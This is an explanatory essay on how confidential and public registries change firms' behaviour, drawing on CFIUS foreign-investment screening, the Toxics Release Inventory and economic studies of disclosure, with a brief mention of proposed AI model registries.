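# Confidential and public registries in technology oversight, and what each changes

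## What registries are, who can read them and how they can change behaviour

A registry, or register, is an official record to which people or firms must report specified facts about an activity. Governments keep registries of companies, medicines, chemicals, medical devices and much else. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must file its identity, uses and toxicology with the European Chemicals Agency. Some governments have begun to ask for comparable filings from the companies that train the most capable AI systems, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national registry for such models. The designers of a registry must decide what firms have to file and who may read it. Filings may be confidential to the authority that receives them or open to the public. That choice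 affects how firms behave, and researchers have measured the effect in several fields.

A licence is permission, which the authority can refuse, while a firm that registers only gives the authority information. A requirement's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. The National Governors Association, in *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), advises American states to treat a "certification" as a licence wherever a worker must hold it to offer a service. In an inspection, an official examines the firm directly, while a registry holds what the firm has written about itself. In a voluntary report, the firm chooses what to disclose, in what form, and whether to report again the next year.

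Some economists have doubted that governments need to compel disclosure. They argue that firms with good news will publish it and buyers will take silence for bad news, so eventually every firm will report. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) respond in *Targeting Transparency* that disclosure may cost a firm more than it earns back, and that consumers often know too little about the normal range of quality to interpret silence correctly.

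In practice governments combine these tools. The US Federal Select Agent Program registers organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, inspects those organisations and runs background checks on key staff. REACH adds an authorisation step for the most worrying substances. If accidents fall after a law of this kind, registration may have contributed little. McKernon and colleagues leave licences and mandatory standards out of their AI proposal to keep the burden on developers small.

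### Who can read a filing

In a government-only registry, only authorities may read individual filings. Notices to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks, work this way. The first American factory-safety laws, in the late nineteenth century, took the same approach. Employers had to record and disclose injury rates, but *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) notes that these disclosures were meant for the government, not for workers.

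A government can choose how far to open a registry. It may give approved readers, such as banks or vetted researchers, access on conditions. Under tiered access, different readers see different fields of the same filing. For example, everyone might see a company's name, but only the authority would see its security arrangements. Under delayed publication, a filing stays confidential until a set date or event. The authority may also keep the original filings confidential and publish only industry totals or an edited account of each filing. Anyone can read the individual filings in a public registry, such as the Toxics Release Inventory, in which American factories report the chemicals they release.

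### Two routes to changed behaviour

Take a firm with a practice that an authority would like to end, and let G stand for what the practice is worth to the firm. A firm that weighs expected losses against gains will drop the practice if

pF + qR > G

where p is the chance that the authority detects the practice and acts, F the penalty it then imposes, q the chance that outside readers notice and act, and R the loss they impose. That loss might be departing customers, a lower share price, a strike or a lawsuit. A government-only registry can work only through pF. A public registry can add qR.

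Suppose a firm gains 100 from a practice (G) and faces a penalty of 500 if caught (F). If the probability of being caught (p) is 0.05, the expected penalty is 25, so the firm carries on. It changes course once p exceeds 0.2. A registry that shows officials where to look and raises p to 0.3 is therefore enough, even if no outsider reads it. If p stays at 0.05, the expected loss from outsiders' reactions would have to exceed 75 to change the firm's behaviour.

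| Case | pF | qR | Sum | Does the firm stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registry, p = 0.05 | 25 | 0 | 25 | No |
| Government-only registry, officials act on it, p = 0.3 | 150 | 0 | 150 | Yes |
| Government-only registry, officials have no time to read it, p = 0.05 | 25 | 0 | 25 | No |
| Public registry, p = 0.05, q = 0.4, R = 250 | 25 | 100 | 125 | Yes |
| Public registry with few readers, p = 0.05, q = 0.04, R = 250 | 25 | 10 | 35 | No |

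The terms also affect each other. Publication can raise p, because a neighbour or a rival who reads the register can complain to the authority. It can also lower p if firms file vaguer statements when they expect the public to read them. If p were 0.3 with confidential filing and 0.1 with public filing, publication would reduce the expected penalty from 150 to 50, and outsiders would have to threaten a loss of more than 50 just to stop the firm from going back to the practice.

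Real values of p can be very low. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016. According to Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, that covered less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under its rules. At p = 0.01, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 to outweigh a G of 100. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, since complaints and serious accidents lead inspectors to the worse workplaces. But managers act on what they believe p to be, and Johnson suggests that many hardly know the inspectors exist.

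Publication has a benefit that the inequality leaves out. Outsiders can use published facts to protect themselves, even if the firm changes nothing. In 2013 China began to monitor air quality across its cities and publish the readings in real time. The programme reached cities in three waves, so Barwick, Li and colleagues (2019), in *From Fog to Smog*, could compare cities that had the readings with cities that did not yet have them. People with access to the readings put off shopping trips and restaurant meals when the air was bad. Purchases of air purifiers almost doubled within a year of the programme's arrival in a city, and a given rise in pollution caused fewer deaths than before, mainly among people aged 60 and over. Barwick and colleagues put the health benefits at 93 billion yuan a year or more, nearly ten times the costs, which include the purifiers and forgone outings. However,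 the readings came from state monitors, so people did not have to rely on polluters' own figures. Self-reported filings would protect people less well if the filers distorted them.

### How a published fact reaches a decision

A public registry is unlikely to change a firm's behaviour if nobody makes effective use of it. Fung, Graham and Weil describe an "action cycle" in which a firm discloses a fact, a reader makes a different choice because of it, and the firm notices that choice and changes what it does. This requires readers to use the fact in their ordinary decisions and the firm to consider their responses in its own. If either step fails, the firm carries on as before.

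People use disclosed information if it is valuable to them, easy to understand and available when and where they make a decision. Most American localities keep the results of restaurant hygiene inspections in government files, and a few put them in searchable databases. Since 1998 Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post a letter grade in the window. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Disclosure rules on hazardous chemicals at work have been much less effective. Employers must post data sheets on each substance, but in one study workers understood only about 60% of the information on them, and many workers can neither change jobs easily nor persuade a manager to change chemicals.

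When disclosed facts are too technical for the people they concern, someone else has to read them. American banks, for example, must disclose their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and district. Few borrowers look at the figures, but community groups and economists have used them to document racial discrimination and to press banks to lend more widely.

Readers' responses must also affect the firm. Fung, Graham and Weil observe that a polluter is unlikely to react if residents read about its emissions and protect themselves by moving away, because the factory loses nothing. Banks were most attentive to their lending figures when they wanted to merge, because they then had to show that they met community lending requirements. In that case, outside readers had influence because of a regulator. Timing also matters. American employers must announce a plant closure or mass layoff 60 days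 ahead, but by then they have long since made the decision. However, Weil and colleagues cite water agencies that acted before the public responded to reports on contaminants, so the absence of an outcry does not prove that publication had no effect.

Where information is published can matter even when it is already public. American mine operators file safety records with the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which posts them on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made publicly traded mine owners also include these records in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) studied the results in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to mines outside the rule, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the University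 of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Productivity fell by 0.9%. Investors read financial reports, but they may not have known about the website or may have found its data hard to interpret.

### What publication costs, and what secrecy costs

People choose their words differently when they expect an audience. Until late 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee believed that staff recorded over the tapes of their meetings. Then they learned that transcripts existed, and the Fed agreed to release them after five years. In *Greater transparency at the Fed*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2015) compared newer members, who still had reputations to make, with experienced ones. After the change, newer members made fewer statements in the policy debate, asked fewer questions and spoke more like the chairman, Alan Greenspan. They also arrived better prepared, with more data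 and staff material, and their colleagues took up their topics more often. The five-year delay did not prevent the loss of candour, but in the later journal version Hansen and colleagues judge that the gain in preparation outweighs the conformity. This may not hold for firms that file facts about their own risks, because they have more to lose from frankness than central bankers do.

Competitors read registers too, and may learn a trade secret or how profitable a line of business is. Some facts would also help criminals. The AI registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would hold a description of the security protecting a model's key components, which would be useful to both regulators and thieves. They recommend confidentiality, within practical limits. Registers that name individuals raise privacy concerns, especially where an entry would show a person's home address. Publishing some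 facts but not others can also encourage harmful behaviour. Weil and colleagues warn that hospitals that must publish a few measures of patient safety have a reason to avoid high-risk patients.

The drawbacks of secrecy are harder to see, because the people who would notice them cannot read the filings. No journalist, rival or researcher can catch a false entry, or find out that the authority received an alarming one and did nothing. Oversight depends entirely on one agency's will and budget, and a new government can change both. Even when filings are public, though, the agency still has to check them and penalise violations. American unions must disclose their finances, but for years the Department of Labor checked only a small share of the reports and imposed modest penalties. Fung, Graham and Weil blame this for the many late or incomplete reports.

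### How researchers separate filing from publishing

A new public registry gives information to the authority and the public at the same time. Researchers try to separate the effect of informing the authority from the effect of informing the public by looking for cases in which only one of them gained information.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 7 per thousand workers in mines under a new rule, and from 10 to 9 in other mines. The estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 2 per thousand, the difference between the two declines. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. The effect it measures depends on how the groups differed. In the study by Christensen and colleagues, the safety records were public throughout, so the comparison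 measures the added effect of printing them where investors look. Comparing firms that must file with firms that need not would measure the combined effect of filing and publication, unless the filings stayed confidential.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a legal threshold with cases just below it, on the assumption that which side they fall on is mostly luck. From 2009, OSHA issued a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty and one with a $39,000 penalty had similar records and nearly the same fine, but only the first was likely to appear in the local paper. Johnson found that a press release cut violations by 73% at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Because the fine hardly changes at the cutoff, the difference in violations must be due to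 publicity.

A press release could bring about the improvement in two ways, by making managers fear trouble with workers (qR) or by reminding them that inspectors exist (p). The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, which suggests that the pressure came from workers. The size of the effect is less settled than its direction. The 2017 draft equated one press release with at least 40 inspections, and the published version, Johnson (2020), with 210. OSHA also picked out serious offenders and sent the news to local papers and the trade press, which does much more to publicise a violation than posting a filing on a website.

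This design fails if firms know the threshold and can choose which side of it they fall on. OSHA never announced its cutoff. When a threshold is written into law, firms may cluster just below it, which economists call bunching and use to measure how firms respond to the rule. They estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule and count the excess just below the threshold.

Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, studied 12 countries where private firms must publish more of their accounts once they outgrow a set size. These firms generally prepare full accounts for shareholders and tax authorities anyway, so crossing the threshold adds new readers but very little paperwork. At least 8% of the firms that would have been just above a threshold for publishing an income statement kept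 themselves below it, and on average they gave up about 6.5% of their assets to do so. At least 4% did the same to avoid a compulsory audit. Firms avoided publication mainly after European rules put the accounts on websites, where competitors could find them.

Bunching, where firms stay just below the size at which a rule applies, measures how much firms will pay to avoid the rule, not whether the rule does any good. It also can't separate the costs of rules that start at the same size. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that American listed firms bunch below thresholds that trigger disclosure and internal governance rules, and estimated the total cost of compliance at 4.1% of the median firm's market value. That total combines the cost of disclosing information to outsiders with the cost of running the company differently.

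## Confidential foreign investment filings in the United States (CFIUS)

CFIUS receives confidential filings on foreign purchases of American businesses and can act on them. The Treasury chairs the committee, whose members include the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. President Gerald Ford created it in 1975 amid concern about Japanese purchases of American technology firms, and at first it could do little to stop a deal. Congress has strengthened it several times since. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 gave it much broader power to change or reject takeovers. That law followed a public dispute over a purchase by Dubai Ports World, which CFIUS had approved but which fell through after Congress and the press took an interest. In 2018 the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extended CFIUS's reach to minority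 stakes and made some filings compulsory.

*Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) illustrates the fear behind the 2018 law with Kateeva, an American startup that developed printers for high-end display screens. By 2016 American venture capital had moved towards software, and Kateeva raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display makers. At the time, CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreign buyer control. The Chinese investors gained more control through a debt agreement in 2019, the founders and senior engineers began to leave, and key manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to shift to China. But Kateeva had few other sources of funding, so blocking the investment might have put it out of business.

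### From filing to decision

The parties to a deal can file either a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration. It may clear the deal, ask for a notice or start its own review. It may also tell the parties that it cannot decide from the declaration alone, in which case they can choose whether to file a notice. In its annual report for 2025, published in August 2026, CFIUS counted 140 declarations. It cleared 92, asked for a notice in 36 cases and reached no conclusion in 11. The parties withdrew the remaining one.

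A full notice starts a 45-day review. If CFIUS needs longer, it opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. Of the 207 notices filed in 2025, 114 went on to an investigation. Officials look at what the American business does, for example whether it supplies the government, holds sensitive personal data or operates near a military site. They also look at the buyer, including whether a foreign government controls it and whether it has done business in countries under sanctions.

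If officials find a risk, they can negotiate a mitigation agreement, a set of conditions on which the deal may go ahead. The company might have to keep certain facilities in the United States, separate its computer networks from the buyer's, limit who may see a technology, or appoint a director whom the government has approved. If no conditions would be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and can prohibit it or order the buyer to sell what it has already bought. The President must announce the decision publicly. Firms filed 2,263 notices between 2016 and 2025, but presidents issued only nine decisions.

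The CFIUS process takes up to 120 days for a deal that goes through every stage once. The parties can get more time by withdrawing the notice, with the committee's approval, and filing a new one, which restarts the clock. Parties withdrew 61 of the notices from 2025, 58 of them after an investigation had begun. In most cases CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. They refiled 51 notices and abandoned the other ten deals. They abandoned three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS either could find no adequate conditions or proposed some that the parties would not accept.

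CFIUS cleared another 15 notices after reaching mitigation agreements, and the President blocked two deals. With the seven abandoned over security, that makes 24 notices, about one in nine, in which a deal changed or failed after the committee reviewed a confidential filing. The share of deals is higher, because a refiled deal counts as more than one notice.

The committee continues to oversee deals after clearing them, and at the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions. Its member agencies made 40 site visits that year, in which they interviewed staff, inspected records and checked who could get into buildings and computer systems. Even if every visit went to a different company, officials checked at most about one agreement in six in person. For the others they relied on the companies' own reports, outside auditors and monitors. Someone with access to the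 company is therefore more likely than a government inspector to reveal a breach.

### Why firms file

Most filings are voluntary. Filing is compulsory for certain investments in firms that make or develop critical technologies, which the rules define mainly by reference to export controls. It is also compulsory when an investor with substantial backing from a foreign government takes a substantial stake in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The parties classed 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 as compulsory, so the other 89 were voluntary.

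The main benefit of filing is a safe harbour. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, neither the committee nor the President will normally reopen it. If the buyer doesn't file, CFIUS can still review the deal on its own initiative, even after completion, and the President can force a sale. For example, if a buyer sees a 2% chance of a forced sale that would cost it $100 million, removing that risk is worth $2 million, which may well exceed the cost of filing and waiting.

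The safe harbour also gives firms a reason to file truthfully, since CFIUS can reopen a case if it discovers a material misstatement. In 2024 it caught a foreign buyer that had submitted forged documents and signatures and lied about where its money came from. CFIUS rejected the filing and imposed a $1.25 million fine, the maximum at the time, and the parties abandoned the deal.

Voluntary filing works least well for the deals that worry the government most, because a buyer who expects refusal gains nothing by filing. Buyers who expect clearance have a reason to file, since they gain certainty for a modest burden. The compulsory filings introduced in 2018 cover some of the deals that buyers would otherwise not file. CFIUS has to look for the rest itself, using public tips, media reports, commercial databases, classified intelligence and referrals from other agencies.

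In 2025 this search turned up thousands of possible cases. CFIUS investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings. In two further cases the parties filed after officials had contacted them but before a formal request. The published figures don't show whether most unfiled deals were harmless or outside the committee's jurisdiction, or whether it had too few staff to pursue more of them. CFIUS describes the cases it finds this way as among its most complex, which is consistent with firms being less likely to submit difficult deals on their own. Firms submitted 347 declarations and notices, far more than the search produced, so the committee depends heavily on what firms choose to send it.

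CFIUS keeps filings secret because, it argues, the promise of strict confidentiality encourages parties to file on time and before they close a deal. The law exempts filings from freedom of information requests and forbids the committee to publish them. Even the fact that two companies have filed is confidential. The rule on *Confidentiality* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) allows disclosure to Congress and in administrative or court proceedings. Companies may also reveal their own filings, and some do.

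The argument is plausible, since two firms discussing a merger may not want rivals, staff or customers to learn of it from a public filing. But it is hard to test, because the rule covers every filing and so leaves no public filers to compare with the confidential ones.

### What the studies measure

Economists have instead studied what happened after Congress passed a 2007 law giving CFIUS more power. In 2008 the committee listed 61 industries critical to national security, which contained about a third of American public firms. Using takeover records from 1990 to 2016, the economists ran a difference-in-differences comparison of firms in those industries with other firms, before and after the law. They measured whether a foreign buyer acquired a majority stake in a firm for at least $100 million. The annual probability of such a takeover fell by about half a percentage point in the listed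 industries relative to the others, a large effect given that only about 2.1% of firms in the sample were taken over in a typical year.

Several checks support the link to the law. The two groups had followed similar paths in the years before it. Takeovers by American buyers, whom CFIUS does not screen, did not fall comparably, though they probably would have if security-related firms had simply become less attractive. Foreign purchases of stakes worth less than $100 million did not fall comparably either. The fall was also about four times as large among firms with many patents, whose technology a foreign government would most want, as among firms with few.

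Filing, however, remained voluntary and confidential after the 2007 law. The committee changed how it treated the filings. Before the law, it cleared 98% of deals without a second-stage investigation, and afterwards it investigated about 45%. Withdrawals rose from under 2% of notices to an average of 12%. In the deterrence inequality, the law raised the expected penalty (pF) but gave outsiders nothing more to react to. The study is therefore good evidence that a powerful authority can change behaviour without publishing filings, but it does not show that the filings themselves deterred anyone.

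The 2018 law let CFIUS review minority investments that came with a board seat, technical information or influence over decisions. It also required advance filing for certain deals in 27 industries. Paine and colleagues cite research by Paine comparing startups in the affected industries with startups in other industries. After the law, Chinese venture capital firms funded about 39% fewer startups in the affected industries relative to the others, and the total number of startups that received venture funding fell by 10%.

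That total is surprisingly large, given that Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds in these industries. A 39% cut in their activity would remove about 4% of rounds, even if every round they left collapsed. The rest of the decline seems to come from American investors. Venture firms that had previously invested alongside Chinese partners cut their investment in American startups by about 29% relative to their investment abroad. Some of the partners' contributions were hard to replace, especially access to the Chinese market. Biotechnology startups with Chinese investors had been 22% more likely to register drug trials in China.

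The law also appears to have done some of what Congress wanted. Before 2018, when the same Chinese investor backed an American and a Chinese biotechnology startup working on similar therapies, the two startups tended to advance together. After the law, that correlation weakened and the Chinese startups fell further behind. This pattern is consistent with investors having carried know-how between the startups until the law hindered them. Paine and colleagues do not claim that the law prevented any particular harm to national security, which is hard to observe.

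The duty to file arrived together with the power to block, so the fall in investment reflects the effects of both. *Selective Scrutiny*, an event study of technology acquisitions between 2013 and 2023, finds that Chinese firms sharply reduced their purchases of American technology companies after the 2018 law, while firms from allied countries kept theirs steady or increased them. If paperwork were the main deterrent, allied buyers should have bought less too. Fear of refusal is a better explanation, though relations between the United States and China also worsened in other ways over the same years, which could have deterred Chinese buyers. Comparing industries with compulsory filing to industries in which CFIUS could review minority stakes but filing remained voluntary would come closer to isolating the effect of the filing rule.

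He, Huang and Jia (2025), in *Shielding or Stifling?*, studied how failed deals affect other firms. They searched news reports from 2008 to 2017 and found 12 deals that a president had blocked or that the parties had withdrawn during the CFIUS process. They then tracked the patents of 2,118 venture-backed American startups in sectors that CFIUS considers critical, comparing sectors that had seen such a deal with sectors that had not. After the first news of a failed deal in a sector, its startups produced about 18% fewer patents, an effect that lasted around three years. Patents in the technologies each firm specialised in fell by about 26%. The researchers argue that many startups hope to be bought by a larger company, so a technology loses value to its developers when foreign buyers seem less likely to get approval.

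The size of the fall is uncertain. The statistical tests account for links between observations of the same firm, but every startup in a sector also received the same news and was exposed to the same market. With only 12 deals and 14 affected sectors, an unrelated slump in a few sectors could explain part of the result.

More importantly for the design of a registry, the startups were responding to press reports. Firms withdrew 204 notices from CFIUS in the same decade. Many of those deals will have gone ahead after a second filing, but others may have failed without press coverage, and other startups could not react to failures they never heard about. The study therefore measures the effect of news about government decisions that emerged from a confidential process, and it provides little evidence about the effect of confidential filing itself.

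### How outsiders can check the committee

CFIUS does not publish its filings or most of its decisions, so nobody outside government can compare two similar deals to see why one passed and the other failed. For the firms involved, the process resembles a "black box", according to He and colleagues. The law does not define national security precisely, and a company's lawyers cannot study past cases to learn how the committee interprets the term. Some harmless buyers may stay away as a result. If so, secrecy makes screening a stronger deterrent, but for harmless and risky buyers alike.

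Paine and colleagues also warn that an industry may lobby for protection on security grounds when it really wants less foreign competition. Because the government keeps its reasons secret, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the threat is genuine. Mistaken clearances are equally hard to see.

CFIUS publishes an annual report that discloses far more than most confidential registries do. It gives the number of filings by country and industry, how long each stage took, and how many deals ended in withdrawal or mitigation. These figures reveal some patterns. In 2025, for example, Chinese investors accounted for 33 notices, more than those of any other country. When CFIUS counts each deal only once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada rank highest, so Chinese investors evidently had to refile more often. But the totals don't show whether the Chinese deals were riskier or whether officials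 treated comparable deals differently.

The law requires CFIUS to report to Congress on every notice, with the outcome and basic facts about the parties, while the public version of the report gives totals. A classified version must also disclose any recommendation that the President block a deal, and members can request a classified briefing about it. This gives people outside the committee real oversight, but it depends on lawmakers having the time and interest to use it, and they can say little in public about a classified briefing. The Dubai Ports World affair suggests that publicity can add a lot, since Congress rewrote the law after an approved deal became a news story.

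Funding is another weak point for CFIUS. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of foreign investments it reviewed grew by 55%, while the staff that member agencies supplied grew by 11%. During the lapses in government funding in late 2025 and early 2026, CFIUS had to pause the deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total. If the filings had been in a public registry, journalists and researchers could at least have kept reading them during the lapses.

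Fines are the most concrete public evidence of how CFIUS treats individual firms. According to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*, the committee issued two civil penalties between its founding and the end of 2022, and seven in the next two years. CFIUS describes all nine on its website but names only one of the companies.

| Year | Fine | Violation | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeated breaches of a security agreement | Not named |
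| 2019 | $750,000 | Failure to restrict and monitor access to protected data | Not named |
| 2023 | $100,000 | Missed deadline for selling a stake | Not named |
| 2023 | $200,000 | Missed deadline for selling a stake | Not named |
| 2023 | $990,000 | No statement of foreign ownership on a website | Not named |
| 2024 | $1.25 million | False statements and forged documents in a filing | Not named |
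| 2024 | $8.5 million | Removal of the independent directors who oversaw security | Not named |
| 2024 | $18 million | Sensitive assets not moved to a protected subsidiary | Not named |
| 2024 | $60 million | Unauthorised access to sensitive data, some of it reported late | T-Mobile |

T-Mobile signed a security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) described CFIUS's decision to name the company as a break with past practice, but the confidentiality rule had not changed. White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments* explains that the committee can disclose more when a company has already made its CFIUS review or obligations public, as T-Mobile had. A firm that never mentions its agreement therefore has a better chance of staying anonymous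 if it violates the agreement.

A US official told reporters that openness about enforcement gives other companies an incentive to comply, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024). An anonymous fine can provide some of that incentive, because it shows other firms what a violation may cost. Naming the offender also lets customers, investors and staff react, and lets outsiders compare the government's account with what they know of the company. The OSHA press releases that improved safety at nearby workplaces named the employer at fault.

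The $990,000 fine shows especially clearly why anonymity is awkward. CFIUS had required an American business to state on its website that it had a foreign owner, so that customers could judge whether to trust it with their data and technology. The business twice failed to keep the statement up, and the committee decided that not knowing who owned the company might have put customers at risk. Those customers could not identify the business from the committee's published account of the violation.

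Many violations never appear on the list. For minor or first-time breaches, officials may send a letter that records the violation without a fine. CFIUS gives examples of what these letters concern but does not publish the letters themselves. Ropes & Gray's *CFIUS Flexes Its Enforcement Authority* (2024) points out that the true number of enforcement actions may therefore be higher than the public count. One example is a failure to make a compulsory filing on time. None of the nine fines was for that offence, although in 2025 the committee formally found two such failures and was investigating others that firms had self-reported. The public cannot tell who the two firms were or how serious their lapses were.

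The Treasury has been more open in a separate programme that covers American investment in Chinese technology. In October 2026 it announced the programme's first fine, of $200,000, and named the company, Amidi, as reported in Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Amidi had not notified the Treasury that a Chinese fund it controlled had put about $92,000 into an AI and robotics company. Naming a firm for failing to file conflicts less with confidentiality than naming one for something in its filing, since the firm has not yet told the government anything in confidence.

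## Public reports of factory pollution: the Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory, the annual public record of the toxic chemicals that American industrial plants release, is nearly the opposite of CFIUS. It gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs it, no power to stop a release. Reported releases have fallen steeply since the inventory began, though it is far less certain how much of the fall was caused by publication. The inventory has become a model for other laws that use disclosure to reduce pollution.

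In 1984 toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people nearby. The disaster strengthened an American campaign for a "right to know" about local chemical hazards, and in 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the inventory. Congress wanted neighbours, consumers and environmental activists to be able to find every factory's figures in one place, according to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*.

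### What a plant reports

Kraft, Abel and Stephan describe the filing rules in a paper for EPA's workshop collection *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). A plant in a covered industry must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and in a year makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds of it. EPA has set lower thresholds for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. For each chemical, the plant reports how much it released to air, water and land or injected underground, and how much it sent elsewhere for recycling or disposal.

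The inventory first covered manufacturers, and in 1998 EPA added metal mines, coal mines and coal-burning power stations. In 2022, 21,752 facilities reported, according to E&E News. The inventory covered 827 chemicals that year, and 522 of them appeared in at least one report.

None of this limits what a plant may release, so a plant breaks the law by failing to report but not by reporting a large number. In the deterrence inequality, the inventory carries no penalty (F) for pollution, so its supporters expected outsiders to supply the pressure (qR). But the inventory also gave officials new information, because no federal agency tracked toxic releases before 1987, as Bui (2005) explains in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*. A fall in releases could therefore be due to either outsiders or officials reading the reports.

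### How far reported releases fell

Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. After EPA added mines and power stations, they fell by 54% between 1998 and 2023, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). Borst (2025) reported in E&E News that releases rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023, though the total was still 21% below its 2014 level.

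A few very large sites can move the national total. In 1999, 50 of about 21,000 facilities accounted for 31% of all releases. EPA's *Trends in Releases* attributes the decline in releases between 2013 and 2022 mainly to metal mines, which disposed of less waste on land. A mine's waste depends on the kind and amount of rock it digs, so that decline may have had little to do with people reading the inventory.

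### Whether the reductions were real

Nobody knows how fast releases were falling before the inventory, because filing and publication began together. If releases had already been falling by 5% a year, they would have dropped by about a quarter between 1988 and 1994 even without the inventory. The first year of data, 1987, doesn't help much because researchers widely regard it as unreliable and often leave it out.

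Plants also report their own figures, many of which are estimates rather than measurements. For example, a plant with 1,000 valves might assume that each leaks 10 pounds of a chemical a year and report 10,000 pounds. If it tests the valves the next year and finds an average leak of 4 pounds, it will report 4,000. Its reported releases will have fallen by 60%, but the air will be no cleaner. EPA warns that companies estimate their releases differently. Early quality checks covered only about 50 plants at a time, and Bui found errors throughout the data, including plants whose reported total was smaller than the sum of its parts.

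Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate a decline. They depend on how much of a chemical a plant uses, not how much it releases, so a plant that cuts its use slightly can drop out of the inventory even if its releases barely change. The two hypothetical plants below use a chemical with a 10,000-pound threshold.

| | Pounds used, year 1 | Pounds used, year 2 | Pounds released, year 1 | Pounds released, year 2 | Pounds reported as released, year 2 |
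|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 12,000 | 9,800 | 3,000 | 2,900 | No report |
| Plant B | 40,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Total | 52,000 | 49,800 | 8,000 | 7,400 | 4,500 |

Actual releases fall by 7.5%, but the inventory shows a fall of 44%. The federal data reveal little about why a plant has stopped reporting. Massachusetts has its own, wider reporting law, and its form includes an optional question about why a plant no longer reports a chemical. In another EPA workshop paper, Lori Snyder used the Massachusetts records to put bounds on how much of a reported decline could come from plants falling below the threshold.

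A plant can also replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, which may be no safer. Bui studied oil refineries partly because they have little room to do this, since crude oil makes up more than 90% of their inputs. Between 1987 and 1992, refineries used more of three important groups of toxic chemicals, yet their reported releases of those groups fell by 1.7% to 22%. They were also producing more fuel overall and shifting towards fuels associated with higher toxic releases. Bui therefore concludes that refineries really did become cleaner.

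This rules out the simplest evasions, but facilities still reported their own releases. Comparing their reports with independent measurements is a more direct check. De Marchi and Hamilton did this for air pollution in 2006 and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings from EPA's monitors. The national decline was probably partly real and partly a product of inaccurate reporting, but no audit has determined how much of the total was real.

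### What investors did

Firms in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day EPA first published the figures, according to a 1995 study by James Hamilton. He also found that journalists were more likely to write about firms with higher releases. In 1997, Konar and Cohen found that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions by more than other firms in their industries.

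Both are event studies, which compare a share's return on a given day with the return expected from its usual relationship to the market. If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls by 0.1% on a day when the market rises by 0.5%, its abnormal return is −0.6%. Researchers average the abnormal returns of many firms and test whether the result is too large to be due to chance.

Bui objects to that calculation. The usual method treats each firm as a separate test, but EPA published every firm's figures on the same day. If bad news about chemical prices had also come out that day, the share prices of a hundred chemical firms would have fallen together, and the method would have counted this as a hundred separate pieces of evidence that the inventory lowered share prices. Bui corrected for this using about 106 oil companies, some in the inventory and some not, and found almost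 no significant reaction to EPA's data releases between 1988 and 1997.

That result weakens the case for investor pressure without refuting it. Toxic releases may matter little to an oil company's value but more to a chemical company's. Khanna and colleagues found in 1998 that investors in chemical firms reacted to repeated publication, once they could compare a firm's record over several years. The firms that lost value later released less at their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, so some of the pollution may only have moved, depending on how the receiving sites treated it.

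### What regulators did

Bui attributes the cleaner refineries mostly to conventional regulation. Refineries already had to control ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, soot and carbon monoxide. Those that spent more on this also released fewer toxic chemicals, and toxic air releases differed between plants in counties with strict air-quality rules and plants elsewhere. This suggests that much of the toxic reduction was a by-product of equipment that refineries installed for other reasons. A researcher who only compared releases before and after the inventory began would attribute the whole reduction to it.

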